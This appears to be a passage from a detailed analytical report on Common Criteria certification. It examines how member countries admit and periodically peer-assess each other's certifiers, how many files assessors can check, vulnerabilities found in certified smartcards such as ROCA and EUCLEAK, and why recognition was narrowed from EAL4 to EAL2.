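NASK also had to supervise its own partners. gov.pl's *The KSO3C project successfully completed* (2023) describes how NASK built the Polish scheme in a consortium with two other state research institutes, which run the scheme's two laboratories. One of these partners, the National Institute of Telecommunications, led the project. All three institutes wanted the scheme to succeed, which may have made it awkward for NASK to find fault with the laboratories. The checklist's impartiality item is about commercial and financial influence and would not obviously cover this shared interest.

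Poland's acceptance appeared on the portal on 10 February 2023, at least 13 months after the audit. The process allows a month for the report, six months for corrections and 75 days for the ballot, which add up to less than ten months. The delay may have come from corrections overrunning, or from waiting for meetings or for the two agreements to coordinate. Poland then had about three years to use its new status before European law stopped its national scheme from issuing new certificates.

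Qatar took longer still. The portal announced it as a consuming member in June 2016 (the Qatari press gives 2015) and as an issuer on 9 March 2023. Most of those years probably went into building the scheme. Siddiqui (2022) reported in May that Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency had accredited one Qatari, one German and one Turkish laboratory for the scheme. If the ballot lasted the full 75 days, the assessors must have finished their visit by late December 2022, about seven months after Siddiqui's report.

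The certifiers of India and Malaysia carried out the audit, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar obtains cybersecurity certification from CCRA*. India had become an issuer only in 2013. The Qatari agency said in a statement that the assessors had found its scheme met all the requirements (Gulf Times, 2023). Hiring laboratories from Germany and Turkey, both of which have issuing schemes, was a sensible way to get experienced evaluators quickly, but the assessors still had to decide whether a new certifier could tell those evaluators they were wrong.

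### Does unanimity protect quality?

Requiring every member's consent makes sense because every member is expected to recognize the new scheme's certificates. The Arrangement is non-binding, so a government that lost a majority vote could refuse to recognize them, and vendors would then not know where the certificates were valid.

Requiring unanimity can also give weight to a lone expert's doubts. If two assessors approve a scheme and a third writes a minority opinion, any government that finds the third more convincing can block admission. Under majority voting, most members would probably follow the team's main recommendation.

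The vote is unlikely to uncover poor work, because the voters rely mainly on the team's report. By the time the ballot opens, the Subcommittee has already agreed that the scheme has corrected every fault the team found. A government may still vote no because it distrusts the assessment or for some other reason. The CCRA's procedure does not require it to explain its vote, so the applicant might never learn why.

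The announcements on the Common Criteria portal between 2013 and 2025 include four new issuers (India, Singapore, Poland and Qatar) and no refusals. This is weak evidence that refusals do not happen, because there is no obvious reason to announce a failed application and the assessors' reports go to the committees rather than to the public. An applicant in difficulty could also withdraw quietly before the ballot. Poland's wait is the closest thing to a documented delay, and nothing suggests that a hostile member caused it. The clearest recorded obstacle to would-be issuers is a general rule from 2006, when the Committee refused to accept purely commercial certifiers or several certifiers in one country.

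Qatar's admission is some evidence that members do not veto applicants for political reasons. Israel, a consuming member with a vote, had no diplomatic relations with Qatar in 2023 and evidently did not block it. But Qatar had few open opponents in the Arrangement, and four successful applications are a small sample. An application from Pakistan, which has been a consuming member since at least 2014, would be a harder test because India would have a vote.

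## Voluntary periodic assessment: how existing schemes are rechecked

A certifier may change a lot over five years of issuing certificates, as experienced staff leave and new laboratories join. Members therefore visit each other's certifiers again, in a voluntary periodic assessment (VPA). Article 6 and Annex D of the Arrangement provide for these visits, and operating procedure 2005-06-21 (version 2.7, November 2020) sets out the steps. The assessors use the same checklist and three verdicts as in a shadow certification, but they have less time and look at different evidence.

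| | Shadow certification | Periodic assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The country's application | The five-year schedule, with the member's written consent |
| Length of visit | Up to two weeks | At most five working days |
| Main evidence | Evaluations that the scheme has overseen, followed closely | Interviews with at least four certifiers and a review of records |
| Who pays | The applicant | The costs are shared |

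### Five days in a working scheme

Applicants under the CCRA have to submit templates of their product list, certificates and certification reports, because they may have few real ones. A scheme due for periodic assessment has been publishing the actual documents for years. The assessors can read them before they travel and arrive with questions about particular products, which partly makes up for the shorter visit.

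What assessors can check on site depends on which records the certifier has kept. Schemes must keep their records for five years, which only just covers the time between two assessments. If an assessment takes place a year late, the scheme may already have destroyed the files from the first year after the previous assessment, as the rules allow, and no assessor would ever see them.

The interviews help the assessors find out whether the certifiers agree, which the file alone would not reveal. Suppose the laboratory testing the German firewall reported that a malformed packet got through, and the file shows that the certifier rightly rejected the vendor's excuse. The assessors could ask three of the certifier's colleagues what they would have done. If one of them would have accepted the excuse, the result depended on who handled the file, and the scheme is not applying the standard consistently.

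People being interviewed usually know which answer the assessors hope to hear, so an interview is better at exposing a certifier who does not understand the method than one who understands it but cuts corners when busy. Four interviews would cover nearly everyone in a scheme with five certifiers but only a small sample in a scheme with thirty, where the findings would depend heavily on who chose the four.

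Schemes can also check themselves before an assessment, because the checklist is public. India's certifier records its internal audits on a form, STQC's *Internal Audit Report* (2024). One annex contains the CCRA checklist for deciding whether a certifier's constitution and procedures comply with the Arrangement, so Indian auditors can ask the same questions that foreign assessors will ask later. The scheme can then write any missing procedures before the assessors arrive. This preparation also makes a clean checklist less informative, because a well-prepared scheme will probably pass on paper whether or not its daily work is good. Assessors have to rely on interviews and records to judge that work.

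Preparation costs more for countries that do not work in English. IPA's *「CCRA定期審査に関する認証関連文書の英訳」に係る一般競争入札* (2020) invites bids to translate the Japanese scheme's certification documents into English for its periodic assessment. The agency chose to judge bids on quality as well as price, which was sensible because the assessors would rely largely on the translation to follow the Japanese certifiers' reasoning.

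### How voluntary is it?

A member must consent in writing before its scheme is assessed, and it may withdraw its consent during the assessment. In principle, a member could stop an assessment after realizing from the assessors' questions that they had found a serious problem.

Governments have good reason to want the right to decline an assessment. According to the CCRA's list of members, Spain's certifier is part of the National Intelligence Centre, Canada's belongs to the Communications Security Establishment (the country's signals intelligence agency), and the American one is in the Department of Defense at Fort Meade. Few governments would give foreign officials a standing right to enter such places and read files there. The Arrangement could hardly create one anyway, since it is not legally binding.

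Members nevertheless seem to treat the assessment as an obligation. The Common Criteria portal refers to participants that are "scheduled to undergo" it. IPA called it the CCRA periodic assessment in its tender, without the word "voluntary". FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the national certifier, expects that the certifier and the private bodies it licenses under the new European rules "will be subject to" the procedure.

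The other members would also probably take a refusal as a sign of trouble, because they know that a scheme in good order gains from a favourable report. Even a scheme with a few faults would therefore do better to show them than to let its peers imagine worse ones. A member that withdrew its consent halfway would be in a still weaker position, because the assessors would return to their own governments knowing what they had already seen.

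This pressure comes only from other members, who know when an assessment is due. A vendor choosing a scheme or an agency buying a firewall would probably never hear that a government had refused to be assessed.

A scheme that refuses a periodic assessment does not automatically lose its status. Article 5 requires the members to accept a certifier as compliant before they recognize its certificates, but it sets no date by which they must renew that acceptance. A member that refused assessment could therefore keep issuing recognized certificates until the other members chose to act.

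### Five years at most, or at least?

Article 6 allows at most five years between assessments, while the operating procedure allows no more than one assessment in five years. Taken literally, the two rules require assessments to be exactly five years apart, so a scheme that hosted a team in June 2024 would have to host the next one in June 2029.

The members presumably aim for five years and tolerate some variation. The maximum interval protects governments that rely on a scheme's certificates, while the minimum protects the scheme from repeated inspections and the other members from extra work. If the limits conflict, the maximum should prevail because, according to the Common Criteria portal, the procedure is meant to expand on the Arrangement's own annex, not replace it.

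The minimum interval between assessments could do harm if a scheme declined soon after a visit. If half its certifiers resigned in 2025, for example, a year after a favourable report, the other members would have no routine way to look again until 2029, when the files from the worst period would be several years old. They could ask the scheme to accept an early visit or raise a formal dispute, but either would amount to an accusation. A scheduled assessment does not imply wrongdoing, because every scheme has to have one.

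It is also unclear when the first five years begin. The first periodic assessment of Poland's scheme was due in 2026 if they began with its audit in 2021, or is due by February 2028 if they began with its acceptance in February 2023.

The pandemic probably also disrupted the cycle. Visits due in 2020 may well have been delayed, as the Executive Subcommittee's spring meeting was, although Japan was evidently still preparing for a visit in October.

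### Who supplies the assessors?

In September 2026 the CCRA's list still contained eighteen authorizing members. If each scheme is assessed once every five years, the members must carry out an average of 3.6 assessments a year. With two assessors on each team, they must fill 36 assessor places every five years, or two per member.

The procedure requires each authorizing member to lead or co-lead one assessment. If this means one per cycle, and every member does only the minimum, members fill 18 of the 36 places, which gives each team a leader but no second person. To fill the rest, either every member must do twice its minimum or some must do much more than others.

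The burden per member does not depend on the size of the Arrangement. Each new issuing scheme adds two assessor places to fill and one more government to help fill them. When the United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates, the Arrangement lost both a scheme to assess and a supplier of assessors. A departure can still cause problems for the remaining members if the departing country had unusually experienced assessors or had been doing more than its share.

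Peer assessment takes few working days. Thirty-six assessors spending five days each on site makes 180 working days per cycle, or two days a year for each authorizing member. Even if preparatory reading and report writing took three times as long as the visit, the total would be eight days a year, which most governments can spare. Finding suitable assessors is harder, because a good assessor has to be an experienced certifier, and certifiers have products to certify at home. A scheme with four certifiers loses a quarter of its capacity whenever one is away on an assessment.

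Over a full cycle, the average member sends out two assessors and receives two, so its travel bill would be about the same whether the host paid for the visitors or each government paid for its own staff. The difference would be noticeable only for a distant scheme such as Australia's. An applicant has to pay for everything because it has not yet sent anyone abroad to assess others.

The procedure also advises against sending assessors from the same nations to a scheme twice in a row. This is easy to follow because, with eighteen authorizing members, fifteen other countries would still be available for each visit. A new team may notice what the last one missed, and it has no earlier favourable verdict of its own to defend. However, it has to learn from the old report what the scheme promised last time.

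Rotation also makes it harder for two schemes to trade favours. If the Subcommittee picked both assessors at random from the seventeen other countries, any given member would have a 2 in 17 chance of assessing any other in a given cycle. Members would assess each other in only about two of the 153 possible pairs (153 × (2/17)² ≈ 2.1). In practice, language, distance and experience affect who assesses whom, but direct exchanges should still be uncommon.

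A more general reluctance to be strict is harder to prevent. Every assessor works for a scheme that will itself be assessed within five years, and assessors regularly meet their hosts in committees. An official who wrote a harsh report might reasonably expect their own scheme to receive one, even if someone else wrote it.

### After a "non-compliant" verdict

Most faults should lead to the milder verdict, "conditionally compliant", and to corrections. The assessors might return a verdict of "non-compliant" if, for example, they discovered that a certifier had been approving laboratory reports without reading them.

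The members would have to accept the report unanimously. Unanimity makes sense at admission, when every government is being asked to trust a new scheme, but in a periodic assessment it lets any one government block a negative report. That government could be the assessed member itself, if it has a vote, or one friendly to it.

But the members can also decide without agreeing on the report. Under Annex H, the Management Committee decides by majority whether a certifier complies with the Arrangement. Since the procedure only expands on the Arrangement, a blocked report should not prevent that vote. Members who had read the report would still know what the assessors found.

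A majority could therefore take away a scheme's status as an issuer against its will, because a vote of non-compliance would remove the basis for recognizing its new certificates. The country would remain a member, since the Arrangement has an article on leaving voluntarily but none on expulsion. It could presumably stay on as a consuming member with a seat on the Committee.

If a majority means more than half of all 36 members, removing a scheme takes 19 votes. Neither the 18 issuing members nor the 18 consuming members could reach that alone. The consuming members, which face no assessment themselves, would need at least one issuing government to vote against a fellow issuer, so the issuers could block a removal by voting together.

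The vote might also leave the older certificates in place, as the British and New Zealand withdrawals did. That was reasonable when neither country had announced any doubt about its past work. In our example, those certificates would be the ones in doubt, and one issued the day before the vote could stay listed for another five years.

A government that did not want to wait could use Article 11, the Arrangement's rule on disagreements. If negotiation and the Management Committee failed to satisfy the government, it could stop recognizing the certificates in question without an assessment report or anyone else's agreement. Article 11 is therefore the only remedy that still works if a scheme refuses assessment, a government blocks the report or the majority prefers to do nothing.

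Withdrawing recognition can also affect products that were evaluated properly. If Canada stopped recognizing German certificates, the maker of our firewall would have to pay for a second evaluation to sell in Canada, even if the BSI's mistakes concerned entirely different products. Germany might respond by scrutinizing Canadian certificates more closely. A cautious Canadian agency could instead quietly buy another firewall. Governments that can protect themselves this way have less reason to start a formal dispute, and the other members may never learn of their doubts.

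### What outsiders can learn

No scheme is known to have published the result of a periodic assessment. The announcements on the Common Criteria portal from October 2016 to December 2025 include admissions and two voluntary withdrawals from issuing, but no assessment result, refusal of consent or forced removal. Nor has any result been found from Italy, India, Malaysia, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden or Norway. An agency's annual report may still mention one, particularly for larger schemes such as those of the United States, Germany and France. The clearest public evidence of any single assessment is IPA's tender, which shows that Japan was expecting one but does not give the outcome.

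The assessors' reports go to the committees and stay confidential, for decent reasons. An assessor reads vendors' design secrets and describes weaknesses in organizations that often belong to a defence ministry or an intelligence service. Officials may also be more candid with their peers if the press cannot quote them. But these reasons apply much less to the dates and verdicts than to the full reports. The members could publish a table showing when each scheme was last assessed and whether it passed, without putting any vendor's secrets at risk. Without such a table, a buyer cannot find out whether a product's certifier was last assessed two years ago or seven.

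If the members kept to their schedule, they carried out roughly 30 assessments between October 2016 and December 2025, with no forced removals on record. If each assessment had a one in ten chance of ending in a forced removal, the chance of seeing none would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the true rate is probably lower. A rate of one in fifty would fit the record, since it would produce no removals more than half the time. This assumes that any removal would have appeared on the portal, which is likely because vendors need to know which schemes they can use.

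Schemes may rarely be removed because they comply with the requirements. Each passed a demanding assessment to join, knows the checklist and can prepare for years, as India does with its internal audits. A scheme that has fallen behind can usually correct its faults before anyone considers removing it. Governments that lose interest also tend to stop issuing certificates voluntarily, as the United Kingdom and New Zealand did. Removals will be rare even with strict assessors if the weakest or least committed schemes stop issuing before their peers have to remove them.

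The less charitable explanation is that the peers are lenient. They will be assessed in turn, they depend on each other's goodwill in the committees, and a "non-compliant" verdict would embarrass a friendly government and upset vendors in several countries. Their report also needs unanimous acceptance, so an assessor who expects objections to the harshest verdict may well settle for "conditionally compliant" and a list of corrections.

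Both explanations are probably partly true. The procedure creates incentives for leniency, and there is real evidence that schemes prepare seriously, though only from a couple of countries. We can't judge which matters more from the absence of removals, because a strict system with diligent members and a lenient one with mediocre members would both produce it. The number of non-conformities in each report would be much more informative. If most teams found several faults and later confirmed that the scheme had corrected them, the assessments would be working even without removals. Leniency would be the better explanation if most teams found nothing in five days at schemes with hundreds of files. The Management Committee has the reports and could publish the counts without naming any scheme.

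## What assessing a certifier reveals about the products it certifies

Even if every peer assessment were strict and every scheme passed, the Canadian agency that bought the German firewall would still not know whether the firewall keeps attackers out, because the assessors examined the BSI and not the firewall. To treat their report as evidence that the firewall is secure, the agency has to accept three separate claims: that the BSI oversees evaluations properly, that its laboratories test well, and that the products they have tested resist attack.

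Peer assessment examines only the claim about the BSI. The assessors may assume that the testing is competent, because the procedure relies on accreditation to check the laboratories. A laboratory may refuse to admit the assessors, in which case the CCRA asks the scheme to try to hold its meeting with the evaluators at the scheme's own premises, so that the assessors can still observe it.

The agency therefore has to infer the rest, assuming that a careful certifier would not tolerate a poor laboratory and that a good laboratory would not pass a weak product. Both assumptions are plausible, but either can be wrong.

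### From the certifier to the laboratory

Certifiers influence evaluations, and sometimes the public can see it. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) cites a vendor's security target whose revision history includes the entry "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs". The TOE, or target of evaluation, is the part of the product that the laboratory examines, and ORs are observation reports, here the certifier's written objections. The certifier evidently thought the vendor had left too much out and got it to include more. Assessors who read that file would have good reason to think well of the certifier.

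Patel, who evaluated products at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, sorts the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes, from a badly drawn boundary at the start to products that drift out of their certified configuration after certification. The paper draws on the standard, published certification documents and Patel's experience. It gives no frequencies, and its first-hand evidence comes from one evaluator at one laboratory, so it can show how failures happen but not how common they are.

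Some of these failures would be hard for any certifier to spot. Suppose the laboratory checks that the firewall rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recorded traffic shows an encrypted exchange and then a closed connection, but not why the firewall closed it. An unrelated fault would leave the same recording. The certifier and any assessors who read the file later have to trust the evaluator's notes.

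Patel also found that laboratories test a product less thoroughly where it is hard to test. When a computer connects to the firewall, the evaluator controls that computer and can vary every detail of the connection. But when the firewall starts the connection, for example to send its logs to a server, the evaluator may have little control over what the firewall sends. The certificate records a pass either way. A good certifier might ask how thoroughly the laboratory tested each case, but only if the laboratory's report gives it a reason to.

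Oversight is better at catching incompetence than lack of effort. If a laboratory misunderstands the method, its reports will usually show it, but a competent laboratory that stops looking for vulnerabilities after two days can write much the same report as one that looked for two weeks.

### What two evaluations can reveal

The assessors also see very few files. Suppose a certifier oversaw a share p of its certifications badly, and the assessors draw two at random and always recognize bad oversight. Both files are sound with probability (1 − p)², so the assessors find at least one bad file with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

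| Share badly overseen | Chance with one file | With two files | With ten files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the certifier handled one file in ten badly, assessors who read two files would have a 19% chance of finding a bad one. They would need to read 22 files to have a 90% chance. A shadow certification probably covers only one evaluation in depth, so the real chance may be closer to 10%. Assessors also make mistakes, and if they recognize only half of the bad files they read, the chance with two files falls from 19% to about 10%.

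Two clean files should therefore change our opinion of a scheme only a little. If we initially thought bad-file rates of 10% and 30% were equally likely, two clean files would raise the probability of the 10% rate from 50% to 62% (0.81 / (0.81 + 0.49)).

All this assumes that files are drawn at random, but a scheme that applies for admission proposes its own candidates. Suppose it has completed twenty evaluations and oversaw six of them badly. Two files drawn at random would include at least one of those six 52% of the time. If the scheme knows which files are bad and offers two good ones, the chance is zero, even if eighteen of the twenty are bad.

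Choosing which files to offer only helps a certifier that can tell its good work from its bad work. A certifier that does not understand the method cannot choose well, and probably has few good files to offer. Shadow certification therefore tests competence better than it tests consistent care.

In a periodic assessment, choosing files non-randomly could help the assessors. The scheme's certificates are public by then, so the assessors could ask for the files on products in which researchers have since found serious flaws. If bad oversight tends to result in vulnerable products, the assessors would find bad oversight more often than the table suggests. But they could not use such a sample to estimate how many of the scheme's files are bad.

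### From a well-tested product to a secure one

Even a thorough laboratory evaluates only what the vendor claims, which excludes any application filtering in the German firewall. Yet buyers tend to take a certificate to mean that a product has no vulnerabilities, Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University in Czechia, said in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*.

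An evaluation's scope can leave out what matters most. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) describe a network camera with a Norwegian certificate. Its evaluation was based on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection. The laboratory and its certifier may still have done everything the standard required.

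The search for vulnerabilities is also limited. According to Patel, a laboratory that evaluates a product against a profile normally searches public sources for known flaws and then tries attacks based on them, using the skills and equipment of a basic attacker. It cannot look up a software library's known flaws if nobody has told it that the product contains that library. At higher assurance levels the laboratory has to consider stronger attackers, but nobody can write down the steps for finding an unknown flaw.

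Finally, the certificate covers only one version of the product. When the vendor releases a security patch, the Canadian agency must either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep running the certified version with a known vulnerability. A vendor can have a minor update covered without a full new evaluation, but this usually takes longer than attackers need to exploit the flaw.

### How often certified products turn out to be vulnerable

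The broadest evidence comes from the sec-certs study by Janovsky and colleagues, who collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria portal. Their software matched product names with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of known flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct. The software linked 88 active and 274 archived certificates, 7% of the total, to at least one vulnerability.

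The true share is probably higher, because the software found a product record in the database for only 684 certificates and could not link the others to any vulnerability. More than half of those 684 were linked to one, but this figure is presumably too high, since products often enter the database when someone reports a flaw in them. The database also barely covers smartcards. The researchers found only two distinct flaws in smartcards, affecting 23 certificates, and left these products out of their further analysis.

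The software counts flaws anywhere in the product, including parts the laboratory was not required to examine, so neither figure is a failure rate for certification.

The dates on which the flaws became public are better evidence about oversight. In 59% of cases the flaw became public after certification, too late for the laboratory to find it in public sources. The other 41% were public beforehand. Many of these are probably harmless, because the vendor had already patched the product or the flaw was outside the scope. But three years after one product was certified, its vendor issued an update to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before certification. A search of public sources should have found them, and the certifier should have asked why it did not. Peer assessors could find a lapse like this in the file.

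The study also compared the flaws with Evaluation Assurance Levels, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A product's level had a correlation of −0.02 with its number of flaws, practically zero, and −0.28 with their average severity, so products with higher levels tended to have less serious flaws but not noticeably fewer. Deeper examination may remove the worst flaws, but vendors who pay for a high level may also be more careful to begin with, and a correlation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

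These results do not show whether products are safer when their certifier is well run. The vulnerability figures pool the certificates of seventeen schemes, and the study has no comparison group of similar uncertified products. The study found that certified products have much the same kinds of weakness as open-source software, with buffer overflows the most common, but this does not show how often such weaknesses occur.

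### One flaw under many certificates

Many certified products contain other certified products. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) traced the references among 5,394 certified products, using software that they expect to classify about 90% of references correctly. They found that 62% of smartcards reuse a component from another certified product, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. Reuse saves money because the laboratory only has to check that the card uses the chip properly, not evaluate the chip again. In November 2023, the ten most widely used components were in 23% of all smartcards with a valid certificate.

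If assessors visit the French certifier and find that it handled a smartcard perfectly, they still don't know whether the chip inside was evaluated properly, because Germany's BSI may have certified it years earlier. A flaw missed in the chip's evaluation can undermine certificates that several countries have issued for products using that chip.

ROCA, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2017, spread in this way. A software library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. The BSI had certified several chips with this library in 2012. One of them was the most widely reused product in the study, and 77 others relied on it directly or indirectly.

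Laboratories generally evaluate chips of this kind at EAL5 or above, and according to Patel, the evaluations of the ROCA chips claimed resistance to attackers with high attack potential. The Arrangement did not recognize assurance at those levels in 2012 and still does not. ROCA is therefore evidence against the evaluation method at its most demanding, but members had not agreed to rely on those extra levels.

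It is unclear what the BSI did with the affected certificates, but the warning was poorly communicated. According to Janovsky and colleagues, an incident report from Austria reached all EU members in June 2017. It named two affected smartcard products with BSI certificates and the company that had put them together, but not the maker of the chip. Estonia's national ID card had a French certificate and used a different Infineon chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use the card to vote online.

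Another Infineon library turned out to be flawed seven years later. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes an attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. The time the library took for part of a calculation depended on secret data, so someone who could take physical measurements of the device while it produced a signature could recover the secret key and clone the device. Roche's slides about the attack reproduce Infineon's own description of the chip family, which presents it as suitable for certification up to EAL6, again far above what the Arrangement recognizes.

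The BSI's response to EUCLEAK is better documented. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI had certified some of the affected products and had to recertify them with corrected software. Secorvo (2024), a German security consultancy, dates the new certificates for three versions of Infineon's firmware to October, about a month after Roche published the attack. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, the BSI also told reporters that German official documents do not use the vulnerable combination of chip and library. Assessors could check whether a certifier can respond this promptly. The response did not help people who already owned a vulnerable YubiKey, some of whom reported that the manufacturer had refused to replace it.

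A vendor can obtain a new certificate without fixing a known flaw. *Chain of trust*, by Janovsky and colleagues, describes vendors who responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the scope of the next evaluation. This can be legitimate when nobody can update the component, but a buyer who sees only the new certificate could easily miss the narrower scope.

According to NinjaLab, Roche's company, the EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had independently had a 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2% (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017). So either the chance was much lower than 5% or the evaluations were not independent, and probably both. Many of the laboratories must have relied on earlier results for the library, and evaluators who learn the same methods tend to try the same attacks.

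A blind spot that certifiers share is a harder problem for peer assessment than a careless certifier. The assessors are certifiers who use the same standard and methods as their hosts, so they are unlikely to notice it. They could have read all 80 files, found that everyone had followed the method, and correctly reported that the certifier complied.

Peers should, however, notice when a certifier breaks its own rules. The German and Dutch certifiers require a fresh evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certified component in a layered product such as a smartcard. Janovsky and colleagues found from public documents that about 1% of Dutch products and 23% of German ones broke this rule. By the same standard, 19% of French products and 57% of Spanish ones did not comply, though recent French products complied much more often. The true rates of non-compliance may be lower, because schemes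 do not publish every re-evaluation.

Two German smartcard files drawn at random would have included at least one apparent breach 41% of the time. Assessors could find more of these by running the same check on all the public documents before they travel. They could then ask the BSI about each apparent breach to find out which are only gaps in the published record.

### Can vendors shop for a lenient laboratory?

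The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, argue that this leads to a race to the bottom, because vendors prefer the most lenient laboratory and strict laboratories lose customers. National authorities are supposed to prevent this by licensing the laboratories, but Anderson and Fuloria knew of none that had lost its licence, however many flaws were found in products it had evaluated. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, knew of none either, and add that laboratories with high standards complain of having lost business as a result.

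Both papers discuss a payment terminal that read customers' cards and PINs in shops. Under its protection profile, tampering with a single terminal should have cost an attacker at least $25,000. Murdoch and his colleagues showed that a criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs.

A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government certifier had reviewed its work. A British banking association ran its own approval scheme and kept the laboratory's name secret. The case therefore shows, if anything, why laboratories need a certifier, and does not show that certifiers fail to control them. Murdoch and colleagues argue that omitting the certifier's review removes pressure from the laboratory.

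In the late 1990s, the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French wrote a protection profile to suit their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government gave way rather than challenge the evaluation and damage confidence in its own laboratories. This is a single case, reported by critics of the system, but peer assessors face a similar temptation to be lenient, because a harsh report could damage confidence in certificates that their own government has accepted for years.

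Defenders of peer assessment can reply that it is meant to find systematic failures of oversight rather than single missed flaws. On this view, shopping for a lenient laboratory pays only if the certifier accepts that laboratory's reports. If the BSI sends thin reports back with questions, using the lenient laboratory becomes slow and expensive, so vendors have no reason to prefer it. Assessors look for these questions in the files. The arithmetic supports this reply when failure is widespread, because two files are enough to expose a certifier that approves everything.

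This is a good answer to the view that ROCA alone discredits the Arrangement. It is less convincing about lenient laboratories, because a laboratory can stop looking early and still write a report that raises no questions. It also doesn't cover failures that affect a tenth or a third of the files. Such failures would matter a great deal to buyers, but assessors who check two files will often miss them.

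Vendors can also shop around for a certifier, since recognition opens the same foreign markets whichever member's scheme they use. Peer assessment ought to be most useful here, because it could hold every certifier to the same standard. The large differences over the 18-month rule suggest it has not done so, at least for smartcards, although members may consider that rule a national matter.

### Data that would decide the question

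The best test would count only flaws that a laboratory should have found, meaning those already public at certification and within the scope of the evaluation. ROCA and EUCLEAK would not count, because finding them took original research. Researchers could then compare the rate of such flaws across laboratories and certifiers, allowing for product type and assurance level.

If the critics are right, these flaws should cluster at particular laboratories, and vendors should move toward those laboratories over time. If the defenders are right, the flaws should be rare in schemes that did well in their peer assessments and more common in those where the assessors found serious non-conformities. If the rate of flaws is unrelated to the assessors' findings, a buyer can learn very little about the products from a favourable report.

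Much of the necessary data is already public. Certification documents often name the laboratory, and the vulnerability database gives a date for each flaw. Someone would still have to check whether each early flaw was present in the certified version and within the scope of the certification. This would be easier if schemes published the analyses that vendors submit with updates, as Janovsky and colleagues recommend. The assessors' findings are confidential, so the Management Committee would have to share them with the researchers.

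The comparison would also need about 300 certificates from each scheme to tell a 7% rate from a 14% rate (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). The 5,356 certificates in the sec-certs study average about 315 per scheme, so the comparison could work for the larger schemes but not for a newcomer such as Poland, which has issued only a few.

A more direct test would be to have a second laboratory evaluate certified products without seeing the first laboratory's report. Someone other than the vendor would choose and pay the second laboratory. This would also cover smartcards, which the vulnerability database mostly misses. A full evaluation often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so even twenty repeats would cost millions. Repeating only the search for vulnerabilities would be much cheaper, and the search is where a lenient laboratory can skip the most work without it showing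 in the report.

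## How much members rely on each other's certificates

Without figures on how often each scheme fails, members' behavior is the best available guide to how far they trust each other's certifiers. Recognizing a certificate is weak evidence of trust, because it requires almost nothing of a government and does not oblige it to buy the product. A government shows more trust when it buys a product based on a foreign certificate without examining it again.

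### The cut from EAL4 to EAL2

Under the arrangement's 2000 text, members recognized certificates up to EAL4 for any type of product. The United States still applied this limit in January 2009, according to the *Announcements* page of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American certifier, run by the NSA.

On 17 September 2012 the Management Committee met in Paris and agreed on a vision statement for the Arrangement. According to CCRA (2012), every member supported collaborative Protection Profiles (cPPs), but two objected to limiting the recognition of all other certificates to EAL2. Changing the Common Criteria text of 2000 required unanimous agreement, so both had presumably accepted the limit by September 2014, when the new text containing it took effect.

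Since then, members have recognized certificates only up to EAL2 unless they are based on a cPP. A cPP may include requirements from levels up to EAL4, but the group that writes it has to show that different schemes can reproduce each other's results.

If the German company has its firewall evaluated at EAL4 without a cPP, the laboratory studies the source code and the BSI issues an EAL4 certificate, but Canada has agreed to rely only on the work that EAL2 requires. The members phased in this lower limit. According to the BSI, certificates from before September 2014 kept their recognition up to EAL4, and evaluations then under way could use the old rules until September 2017.

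### Why members narrowed recognition

The Committee expected cPPs to help evaluators achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". EAL4 certificates from different schemes were probably not comparable already, or the Committee would not have needed a new approach.

The Americans also had practical reasons to prefer profiles. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), a brochure for buyers and vendors, describes testing against profiles as faster, cheaper and more predictable for vendors, and more precise for buyers. These advantages would exist even if members trusted each other completely, so distrust was not the only reason for the cut.

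Part of the problem was that EAL4 meant different things for different products. In slides from CARDIS 2012, a smartcard research conference, a speaker linked a "retreat to EAL2" for most product types to the realization that EAL4 may mean something different for a smartcard than for a larger product. A laboratory can study a much larger share of a smartcard's code than of an operating system's. Two competent certifiers could therefore accept different amounts of work at the same level without either breaking a rule.

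*Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), by the laboratory atsec, gives a blunter explanation. It argues that the Management Committee had "utterly failed" to establish a common and sufficiently high standard, and that some nations had apparently decided they could no longer trust each other's certificates at the old levels. The "apparently" suggests atsec inferred this from the vision statement. atsec also sells evaluations, and deeper ones cost more, so it had a commercial reason to dislike the cut.

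atsec (2013) later blamed the Arrangement's management for not specifying how technically competent schemes and laboratories must be, and for lacking detailed procedures to oversee them. It also counted 119 Protection Profiles on the Common Criteria portal, none of them a cPP. Almost a year after agreeing to cut back the old kind of recognition, members still had nothing to replace it with.

### What the cut says about peer assessment

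Periodic assessments had been part of the Arrangement since 2000, so each of the original schemes should have been assessed twice by 2012. If those assessments had convinced everyone that all the certifiers judged EAL4 evaluations soundly and consistently, members would have had no reason to narrow recognition out of distrust.

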